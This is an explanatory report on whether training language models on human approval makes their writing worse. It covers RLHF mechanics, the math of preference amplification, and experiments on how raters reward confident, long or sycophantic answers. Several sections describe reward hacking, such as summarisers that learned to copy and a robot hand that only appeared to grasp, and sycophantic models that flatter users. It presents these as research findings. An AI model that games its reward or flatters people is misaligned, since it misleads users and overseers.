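# Does training on human approval make language models write worse?

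## How models learn from human approval, and what worse writing means

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies first train a model on an enormous body of existing text. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the model into an assistant that answers questions. Part of post-training relies on approval. Someone compares two answers to the same prompt and picks one, and training then makes answers like the chosen one more likely. Several methods work this way, and this report calls them all approval-based training.

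Many readers dislike the prose of language models trained on human approval, describing it as smooth and confident but thin in content. The training is an obvious possible cause, because a person choosing quickly between two answers may well pick the one that sounds better. Understanding the evidence on whether this happens, and whether it makes the writing worse, requires some idea of how the training works.

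### One prompt, step by step

Given the prompt "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?", a base model, which has trained only on predicting text, may answer, or it may produce four more questions, since questions like this often appear in lists on the web. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the problem as a mismatch of objectives, because predicting the next word of a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks. Their remedy, which OpenAI applied to GPT-3 to make InstructGPT, became the standard method around the launch of ChatGPT.

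Training on human approval begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write and judge answers, and the fine-tuning set contained about 13,000 prompts. After this stage, the model treats the prompt as a question and answers it.

The next step is to compare answers. A language model chooses each next word partly by chance, so the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. Suppose that answer A explains the idea in two plain paragraphs and admits that one point is disputed, while answer B has a confident opening, headings and a list of applications. A rater, meaning a person who judges answers for training or evaluation, reads both and picks B. The record that B beat A on this prompt is called a preference judgement. It doesn't include the rater's reason, so B may have been more complete or may only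 have looked like more work. Nathan Lambert, who helps to train the open Tülu and Olmo models and has written a textbook on these methods, writes in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense. The rater only preferred it to the alternative shown, and both can be wrong. Some interfaces let raters show how strongly they prefer one answer (Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale), but the training still used only which answer they preferred.

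Nobody can pay people to judge every answer in a long training run, so a second network, called the reward model, scores each answer to a prompt instead. Engineers adjust it until it tends to score the answers raters preferred above the ones they didn't. Ouyang and colleagues used rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts. The reward model learns only from the texts and the raters' choices, so if preferred answers tend to have headings, headings help it predict what a rater will pick, whatever the rater's reasons.

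The last step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the reinforcement learning itself. The model writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts without human labels for this step. The cycle repeats many times, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The score is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for what the raters would have chosen, which is itself a proxy for quality.

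Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the same kind of data, pairs of preferred and rejected answers, according to Song's (2026) survey, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference.

In *Beyond “Just Style”*, Lambert prints the answers that two checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) from the Tülu 3 family gave to this same prompt. The SFT checkpoint wrote four paragraphs of continuous prose. The later checkpoint, trained with a variant of DPO that controls for length, wrote an answer well over 1.5 times as long, with five numbered points, a list of applications and a list of challenges. Lambert judges the information in the two answers to be similar and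 attributes the added structure and length to the preference training. This is one prompt and one family of models, so it illustrates the suspicion but does little to confirm it.

### Who does the approving in 2026

In 2022 the approval came from contractors. The picture is now a good deal messier.

Language models now do much of the comparing that human raters used to do. According to Lambert in *Lecture 7*, using these AI judges became the default after some early debate. Price explains much of the change, since a human preference judgement costs roughly $1 to $10 or more and an AI one costs less than a cent. Lambert also repeats a rule of thumb from those debates, that human judgements are noisy but not very biased, while AI judgements are consistent but introduce systematic biases into the data. Song's survey lists several of these biases, including a preference for output from the judge's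 own model family. Lambert reports that the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive asset.

An AI judge can also work from written principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, the judge picks the answer that better fits principles such as truthfulness. A rubric is a checklist of more specific criteria, often written for a single prompt. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two dominant training signals in areas where no automatic check exists.

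Users also give feedback by clicking thumbs up or down, or by choosing between two answers that ChatGPT shows them. Some companies train on these votes and others only use them to compare models, but outsiders usually can't tell which. In one documented case, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia trained a reward model partly on votes from Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two models.

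The largest change is the growth of training on verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks rather than opinions, such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a primary stage of reinforcement learning on these rewards, followed by a separate RLHF stage for instruction-following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. By November 2026, reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards was a standard part of post-training, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). Labs have also moved away from the single pipeline of 2022, according to Lambert and Timbers's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (2026). It is now common, though not universal, for a lab to train several specialist models and then train one general model to match each of them in its own field.

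Training is sometimes still called "RLHF" when some of the human feedback has been replaced. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, has an RLHF stage in which an existing open reward model supplies the scores. The prompts come from an older public dataset of human preferences, but the training does not use its human labels.

Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and says in *Training Overview* that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. So the best descriptions are of open models, while many of the complaints are about the closed models that most people use.

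This makes it hard to tell where a habit came from. Suppose an assistant ends every answer with a cheerful summary. The contractors who wrote the example answers may have ended theirs that way. Human raters or an AI judge may also have scored such answers higher, and the judge was probably trained on approval too. A model can also copy the habit from another model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that Nvidia refreshed its fine-tuning chat examples with answers written by Qwen, Kimi and Gemma models, which other companies make. If any of those models had picked up the cheerful summary from preference training, Nvidia's could learn it by imitation before any preference training at Nvidia.

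Comparing the base model with the finished product can therefore overstate the effect of human approval, because it includes every other change made in post-training. Comparing the SFT checkpoint with the one after RLHF isolates the effect better, but it can understate it if approval had already shaped the examples used for SFT.

Some of the causes may have nothing to do with approval. In *Why AI writing is mid*, an opinion piece in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert blames approval for part of the problem. He argues that averaging many people's tastes suppresses quirks, and that workers paid per item have a reason to pass over rich, slow prose. But he also points out that companies train models to be neutral on sensitive topics, and that there is little money in good writing. Lambert does this training for a living, but his essay is more useful for suggesting possible causes than as evidence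 for any of them.

### What counts as worse

"Good writing" is too vague to test. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, ran into this problem when they asked people to pick the best of four summaries. A rater may have a clear view on whether a summary is accurate and a separate one on whether it repeats itself, but must make a single choice among summaries that each have some fault. The data don't show how the rater weighed those faults, so it makes more sense to assess each one separately.

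False claims are the simplest. A checker compares each statement with a source and counts the ones that fail.

Assertiveness is how confidently a text states its claims, whether or not they are true. A text has unearned confidence when it is more assertive than its accuracy justifies. A text can also be less assertive than its accuracy justifies. For example, Ouyang and colleagues listed "long hedging answers to simple questions" among InstructGPT's remaining mistakes.

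Padding is whatever a reader could delete without losing information. Substance is the specific, relevant and non-redundant content of a text. Lack of substance is related to padding but distinct from it, because even a short, true text can have almost no substance ("Good communication matters in any relationship"). Substance is the hardest item here to measure, because someone has to decide what was relevant.

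Repeated phrases are words and constructions that turn up far more often in models' writing than in human writing, and they are easy to count. Sameness across texts is the tendency of different answers to resemble one another in shape, wording or ideas, even when the prompts differ. Nobody can see it in a single answer, and a rater who compares two answers to one prompt can't see most of it, so preference judgements capture very little of it.

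These faults can move separately. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a text that the user supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. That is a large improvement, in the same model that gave the long hedging answers, and a single verdict of "better" or "worse" would hide half of it. (It is also a comparison across the whole recipe, so the example answers may deserve some of the credit.)

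The list leaves out fluency, partly because base models already write grammatical, readable sentences before any rater gets involved, and hardly anyone complains that chat assistants can't. The more important reason is that if raters mistake fluency for quality, a measure of quality that rewards fluency has the same flaw. Ziegler and colleagues found a large gap between fluency and accuracy. Their starting model, with no training on summaries, wrote natural, plausible-looking ones, but only 6 of the 30 they checked from each of two collections of texts were accurate.

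Voice, wit and surprise are missing too, and Lambert would treat voice as central. These qualities are hard to count, so the best evidence about them is what readers say.

### Four links

The claim that approval-based training makes models write worse is really several claims in a row:

1. Raters favour some feature, such as a confident tone, beyond what it adds to the answer. Experiments on raters test this, ideally with pairs of answers that differ in that feature and nothing else.
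2. The reward model learns to score the feature highly. Researchers can audit a reward model by adding the feature to an answer and seeing whether the score moves, and they can search preference data to see whether winning answers have more of it.
3. Training amplifies the feature. This takes checkpoints from before and after the preference stage, or a single verbal habit that someone has traced back through a model's training.
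4. Readers are worse served. Here the evidence is fact-checks of the answers and the verdicts of readers, preferably people who had no part in the rating and more time than the raters did.

Any link between these can fail, so an experiment on raters doesn't settle the quality of the prose, though people often conflate them and cite such experiments as if it did. Under DPO the second and third merge, since there is no separate reward model to examine. Engineers can also intervene between them. The Rufus-Air recipe subtracts points for long answers, so even if its reward model favours length, the trained model won't necessarily be long-winded. Experiments that change only the training signal are especially useful because they test several links at once.

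People take the fourth link for granted more often than the others, but there is a serious case against it. Lambert argues that style is a large part of what people value in a text, and that preference training, when done well, makes models easier and more pleasant to use. On that view, the rater who picked the answer with headings may have been right, and readers may be better off when training amplifies a feature that raters favour.

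### The summarisers that copied

The worry is older than chat assistants. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI ran some of the first experiments that trained a large language model on human preferences. They used a version of GPT-2 and hired labellers through Scale AI to pick the best of four outputs. They collected 60,000 choices for summaries of Reddit posts and another 60,000 for summaries of news articles. They then trained the model on about two million of its own summaries, which the reward model scored.

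Labellers preferred the model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news. The researchers called this "worrisome" and found that the model was mostly copying, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. Labellers slightly preferred summaries that simply copied the first three sentences, choosing them over the trained model's 55% of the time on Reddit posts and 60% on news.

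Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for the copying. The first was that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying, and the copied summaries were more accurate. On Reddit posts 26 of 30 were accurate, and on news 29 of 30, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on the human-written summaries. But they thought accuracy alone did not explain why labellers strongly preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written. Their second explanation was that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate, which would let them work faster but teach the model to copy.

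The researchers never established that labellers did this, and they partly blamed poor data quality, because bad labelling was hard to catch when judgements were collected while the model trained. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, and with the hired labellers less than half the time. They also warned that it was "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who had trained it, since a good result might only show that the model had learned their habits. They suggested, among other things, having labellers describe what was wrong with a summary or correct it, instead of picking a favourite.

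## Why optimising for approval could distort prose

OpenAI's labellers in 2019 strongly preferred copied sentences, and the model they trained copied most of the time. A preference about wording can be much weaker. For example, a rater might pick the more confident of two answers only 55 times in 100. The mathematics behind RLHF suggests that training can turn even a slight preference like this into a conspicuous habit in the model's text.

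### From a slight leaning to a stock phrase

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It gives each answer a reward, r, and assumes that the odds of a rater preferring answer A to answer B are exp(r_A − r_B). Equal rewards mean even odds, and an advantage of 1.1 means odds of about 3 to 1. Engineers use these odds to fit the reward model to the raters' choices. The odds depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them.

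The penalty for drifting from the starting model, or reference model, has a standard form too. As Song gives it, training maximises the average reward minus β times the drift, so a larger β penalises drift more heavily. For a single answer, the drift is the logarithm of the answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. The average of this quantity over the trained model's answers is the KL divergence.

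If training could set the probability of every answer freely, the best solution would have a short formula. Write π(y) for the probability of answer y under the trained model and π_ref(y) for its probability under the reference model. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't bring any gain, so r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives:

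π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

At the optimum, each answer's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The formula uses ∝, meaning "proportional to", because the results must then be rescaled to add up to one. DPO is derived from the same optimum, so it has the same effect even though it doesn't use a separate reward model.

Now suppose that a phrase multiplies an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.24, a figure from human-rated pairs in the public dataset HelpSteer3. Between two otherwise equal answers, the one with the phrase wins about 55% of the time. Its reward advantage is ln 1.24, or 0.215. If β is 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of using the phrase by exp(0.215/0.1), which is about 8.6. A phrase that the reference model used in 10% of its answers, or at odds of 1 to 9, would then appear in about 49%.

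The result depends heavily on how common a phrase was to begin with. With the same advantage and the same β, a phrase found in one answer in a thousand would still appear in fewer than one in a hundred, while a phrase found in half of them would reach 90%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this. A trait becomes more common at the optimum exactly when it has a positive covariance with the exponential of the reward among the reference model's own answers. If a share p of those answers has the trait, the size of the change also scales with p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the trait is very rare or nearly universal. Optimisation therefore amplifies habits that the model already has some of the time. The paper also shows that when optimisation is strong, a few answers with extremely high rewards can make a trait more common even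 if the trait lowers the reward on average.

This account simplifies real training. The formula treats each answer's probability as independently adjustable, whereas a network uses the same weights for every prompt and answer. Shapira and colleagues note that PPO, a common algorithm for the reinforcement learning step, is designed to approximate the optimum when it runs close to convergence on a flexible enough network. A run that stops early falls short of the optimum. The example also assumes that the reward model has learned the 0.215 exactly, that the phrase adds the same amount to every answer, and that the phrase doesn't tend to appear alongside anything else that raters like or dislike.

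The value of β needs even more care. As *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out, multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing β by that number, so "β = 0.1" means nothing until someone gives the scale of the rewards. The example uses the Bradley-Terry scale, on which a difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds. On that scale, the same phrase could end up almost anywhere:

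| β | Odds of using the phrase multiplied by | Share of answers with the phrase (10% before training) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 2.9 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 49% |
| 0.05 | 74 | 89% |

### When a higher score means a worse answer

Amplifying a phrase doesn't by itself make writing worse, but overoptimisation does by definition, because it means optimising a proxy so far that the quality it stood for falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this with a large reward model from the InstructGPT project, called the gold model, because getting a "true" score from human labels at every point of training would have cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on these labels as proxies, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked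 both the proxy and gold scores.

The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve d(a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Under best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the highest-scoring one, the curve was d(a − b·d). That formula was chosen after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

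Gao and colleagues mostly blame the fall in the gold score on answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. They give the example of a proxy trained on data in which longer answers were always better. The proxy learns that longer is better, and optimisation then produces answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. They had seen this in other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up, where optimised models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been preferable. They also show that simple random noise in the proxy would waste some of the optimisation but would never, on its own, turn the gain into a loss.

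That looks a lot like the padding that readers complain of. But the gold model was itself a model of human approval, so the experiment could measure only how far a reward model departs from the judgements it imitates, not how far those judgements depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. A reward model that copied its raters perfectly would remove the overoptimisation they measured but keep every mistake the raters make. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studies overoptimisation in DPO and related methods.

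*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. In one example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the robot gets credit only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse cleaning plan above a better one. If the robot gets credit only for the attic, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, even though those two rooms together matter more. Roughly, a proxy can leave things out as long as they matter no more, taken together, than any single thing it includes. Approval leaves out every error that the rater didn't catch, and it's hard to believe that those errors always matter less than, say, a pleasant tone.

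Their main theorem is much more restrictive. If behaviour can involve chance and every possible mix of probabilities counts, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every behaviour the same score. Considering only behaviours that already score well on the proxy doesn't change this. Useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite list of behaviours, but a language model picks its words by chance and training can adjust its probabilities continuously, so the more restrictive result seems the relevant one. Still, Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts any reversal in ranking, however small or unlikely to arise in training. A hackable proxy could go wrong, but they note that in practice people have usually managed to avoid the worst outcomes with some care.

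### The pull towards expected wording

A general preference for familiar text could also distort prose, even if raters don't like any of the particular features discussed so far. Psychologists have long found that people prefer text that is predictable and easy to process, and tend to find it more truthful. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that raters therefore favour familiar wording when answers are equally good. The paper calls this typicality bias and uses it to explain the loss of variety that researchers have measured in models after post-training.

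To measure familiarity, they take the logarithm of the probability that a base model gives to a text, because a base model has learned from an enormous body of writing which wordings are common. Apart from a term that cancels out later, the reward then has two parts, real merit and familiarity, with α for the strength of the bias:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives:

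π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

Any positive α raises the old probabilities to a power greater than one, which makes likely wordings even more likely. Suppose the reference model uses two equally good ways to open a letter, one 60% of the time and the other 40%. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, the power is 5. Raising 0.6 and 0.4 to the fifth power gives about 0.078 and 0.010, and rescaling them to add up to one gives 88% and 12%. The second opening falls from 40% to 12%, though it was just as good as the first. A clearly better answer can overcome this bias, but when many answers are about equally good, as with jokes and stories, the bias consistently favours the more familiar ones.

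Training a model to imitate human examples does not inherently sharpen its output in this way. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, fine-tuned four models on people's answers to three large surveys and on human solutions to coding problems. Some models started out less varied than the human data and others more varied, but with enough examples both groups moved towards the human level. By contrast, the sharpening that Zhang and colleagues describe would persist however much preference data a lab collected.

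Zhang and colleagues tested whether raters have this bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer that was more probable under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Each increase of one standard deviation in the difference in typicality raised the odds that the more typical answer got the higher rating by 42 to 47%. In four other preference datasets, the more probable answer was preferred 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, though GPT-4 supplied the judgements in one of them.

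This is decent evidence that α is positive, but much weaker evidence that the sharpening is strong. The regression used the average log-probability per token (a token is a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For two answers of 200 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the average becomes about 0.003 on the total, and with β at 0.1 the power is about 1.03, far below 5. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A clumsy or irrelevant answer may be correct but improbable, and a rater who marks it down isn't showing a bias.

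Zhang and colleagues also proposed a remedy that needs no retraining. The user asks for several answers, each with its probability, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse by an automatic measure of meaning. When a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model continued poems, the method kept about 67% of the base model's diversity, compared with 24% for a direct request. This suggests that much of the variety survives training but direct requests don't bring it out. The method takes more computation, and less capable models sometimes write worse with it.

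The probabilities may not be the part that helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the method does about as well as asking a model for all the answers at once, or slightly worse. Human judges in Zhang and colleagues' own study rated the diversity of jokes, on a scale of 1 to 4, at 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. Adding probabilities helped more with poems and stories. In any case, the success of a prompting method can't show that typicality bias caused the sameness, because the method might work just as well if the sameness had another cause.

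### What a choice between two answers leaves out

Raters can only penalise errors they notice. Suppose that answer A is correct but hedged, and answer B is confident but contains a mistake. Raters who spot the mistake choose A. The others go by tone and choose B 60% of the time. If one rater in five spots the mistake, A wins 52% of the comparisons, and training favours the correct answer. If only one in ten does, B wins 54%, and with β at 0.1 the optimum multiplies the odds of B over A by about five. The answers tie when one rater in six spots the mistake. These numbers are invented, but they show how much can depend on raters' time and knowledge. Collecting more choices from equally hurried raters would only make the estimate of their preference more precise.

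Even a careful expert can't see repetition across texts, so the reward doesn't fall as a phrase becomes more common. The phrase in the earlier example adds 0.215 to the reward whether it appears in a tenth of all answers or half of them, although a reader who sees it every day may be tired of it. Zhang and colleagues print three stories that a model wrote from the opening words "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman named Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold. Each is an acceptable start to a story, and a rater who saw it next to a different story might reasonably choose it.

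New rounds of comparisons don't necessarily correct this. Once most answers contain the phrase, both answers in many pairs will contain it, and a rater's choice between them doesn't show whether raters like the phrase.

### How far the argument goes

The penalty is meant to prevent this sort of drift, and it does limit it. With β at 1, the phrase goes from 10% of answers to only 12%. But the same β applies to everything the model learns, so an improvement that raters prefer by 3 to 1 would go from 10% of answers to just 25%. A lab that wants large improvements therefore has to accept a weaker penalty. Making a single phrase much more common also adds little to the KL divergence. If nothing else about the answers changes, taking the phrase from 10% to 49% of answers adds about 0.49, only a little more than picking the best of three answers does. Picking the best of 1,000 adds about 6.

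Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping the training early. It did not improve the gold score at any distance from the starting model, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Skobelev and colleagues cite theoretical work in which common combinations of reward and penalty still produce a narrow range of answers.

However, approval often tracks quality, and the exponential amplifies good traits just as well. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) proves that if the reward equals true quality, the optimum is never worse on average than the starting model, however strong or weak the penalty is. With β at 0.1, an improvement that raters prefer by 3 to 1 goes from appearing in 10% of answers to more than 99.9%. A similar effect may explain InstructGPT's lower rate of made-up claims. Gans also considers a reward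 that mixes true quality with a spurious feature. The spurious feature can come to dominate as the penalty weakens, and in one example he gives, training makes good answers rarer.

The same training run can easily make a model more useful and more irritating to read. If the phrase is equally common in accurate and inaccurate answers, training increases both accuracy and the use of the phrase.

The theory also doesn't predict how large the change will be. In the table above, the phrase appears in anywhere from 12% to 89% of answers, depending on β, which outsiders rarely know for a commercial model. Shapira and colleagues tested their account on the direction of the change, and found that the gap in reward between agreeing and correcting answers predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall. Even the direction depends on what raters like, which the formulas take as given. If raters had disliked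 the phrase by the same factor of 1.24, training with β at 0.1 would have cut it from 10% of answers to about 1%.

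## Experiments on what sways human raters

Training can amplify a preference for confident prose only if raters already have that preference. The obvious test is to change a text's tone but not its content and see whether people rate it differently. Changing only the tone is hard, because a model told to sound confident also makes different claims. The most useful experiments therefore compare the errors raters noticed with a separate count of the errors in the text.

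### What an overall score leaves out

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to explanations. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the datasets that supplied the prompts. One group of crowd workers marked each text for ten kinds of error. A separate group, who didn't see the list of errors, gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important.

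The ten errors were harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, acting like a person or offering things a chatbot can't do, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, ignoring instructions on format or length, irrelevance, factual errors, misrepresenting material in the request, and self-contradiction. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each error lowered the overall score. Six had a measurable effect. Refusals had the largest, while factual errors and misrepresentation had much smaller effects. The other four were the rarest, so raters might still have minded them.

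Factual errors may have had little weight in the scores because many scorers didn't notice them. The workers who marked errors were asked to look facts up, but the scorers were asked only how happy they would be with the response if they had sent the request themselves. Whether scorers missed the errors or didn't care about them, training on their scores would do little to discourage false claims.

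Asking for a separate judgement of accuracy only partly solves this. To check that workers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues included responses that belonged to a different request. Workers rated these below the other response in the pair more than 97% of the time. But they also marked them as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, although answering the wrong request doesn't make a response less true. The researchers suspect that workers first formed a general impression, which then influenced how they judged each error.

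### Confident errors

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions about style. The four instructions were to answer cautiously and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic; to answer authoritatively and persuasively; to use simple words; and to use complex, technical language. Crowd workers marked errors in 1,500 responses, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. The percentages below exclude refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% of responses under the cautious instruction.

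| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, authors | Misrepresentation, crowd | Misrepresentation, authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The crowd wrongly found the fewest factual errors in the assertive responses and the most in the cautious ones, reversing the authors' ranking of the three levels of assertiveness. The crowd's error rate was about an eleventh of the authors' rate for assertive responses and more than half of it for cautious ones. Complex language made little difference to how many factual errors the crowd marked.

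These workers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of responses, and the median pay across the experiments was a little over £13 an hour. That suggests they spent less than three minutes reading a request and two responses, and checking both responses for a list of errors.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Hosking and colleagues concede that their own ratings weren't strictly unbiased. The 300 responses were also spread over five instructions, so the rates rest on roughly 14 assertive responses with factual errors and 6 cautious ones. The crowd's figures also seem to understate how often individual workers spotted errors. In the first experiment, which had a similar set-up, the researchers combined four workers' marks by majority. If each of four workers independently spots one error in five, a majority vote that counts ties as half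 records only about one in ten. In the previous section's invented example, the confident wrong answer won when fewer than one rater in six spotted its mistake. Individual raters in this experiment could have been above or below that rate.

A separate group scored the responses for assertiveness, and these scores had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality. The correlation for complexity was 0.53. The assertiveness correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the form asked how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and people presumably find good answers more persuasive. Comparing responses by their hidden instructions is a better test. Responses written under the assertive instruction scored slightly higher for quality than those with no instruction, and the cautious ones scored lowest. So sounding unsure seems to lower scores more than sounding sure raises them, though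 part of the drop may be because the cautious answers were less helpful.

Hosking and colleagues also looked for an effect of training. Raters found Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, a model trained with RLHF, more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality score. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF may raise assertiveness more than quality. The evidence is very weak, because the two models differ in size, developer and training data, and Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on preference scores, though not with the same kind of reinforcement learning. Llama 2's responses could also be timid. When asked for a sloe gin recipe with no instruction about tone, it warned that making the drink at home might be illegal and advised against trying.

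Trusting a confident tone is reasonable if the tone is related to accuracy. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right, given only the question, the answer and the model's explanation. The researchers had the models open their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people's estimates rose with each level of confidence. In the subset of judgements where the wording matched the probability the model gave its answer, people were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones than they were with the models' ordinary explanations.

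Steyvers and colleagues suggest that preference training might be the reason, if raters choose explanations that sound convincing. They also offer an alternative that doesn't involve raters, which is that once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it.

### Longer explanations

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. For one model, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest kind gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words. People trusted the answers more when the explanations were longer, but they were no better at telling which answers were right. A standard measure of this ability is the chance that someone gives more confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The average was 0.54 with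 long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. It was about 0.6 with the models' ordinary explanations, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own internal probabilities.

This effect comes almost entirely from padding, since the extra words raised participants' confidence without adding useful information. Still, participants judged one answer at a time and were not asked which explanation they preferred. Hosking and colleagues did ask for overall scores, and found that longer responses scored higher until they became repetitive.

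In a small experiment reported in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 professionals read explanations of 15 reasoning problems and judged whether each was correct. For seven of the problems, the explanation gave otherwise sound reasoning but ended with the wrong conclusion, so a careful reader could have found the error without outside knowledge. By the researchers' estimates, people caught about 25% of the errors in short explanations, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. They accepted about 72% of the correct short explanations and about 76% of the wrong ones, so they weren't telling the two apart.

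However, Friedman and colleagues sorted existing explanations into three groups by word count rather than writing each explanation at three lengths. This left only two or three wrong explanations in each group, on different problems, and some errors may have been easier to see than others. The longest explanation was only 150 words, much shorter than many chatbot answers. The low detection rates are more convincing than the advantage of medium length.

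### Answers that take the reader's side

People also reward agreement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people on advice about personal conflicts. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum, whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed the poster's actions or sided with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

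In all three experiments, people rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher. After receiving them, people were also more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Participants in the live chat trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. If advice is meant to help someone see a dispute clearly, these people preferred the worse advice.

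One of the imagined-dispute experiments also varied whether the reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. This had no significant effect on quality ratings, which counts against the idea that raters will reward any pleasant manner. The verdict did affect ratings, and so did the supposed author. In the other experiment, an AI wrote all the replies, but people rated a reply about two-thirds of a point higher on a seven-point scale if they believed a person had written it.

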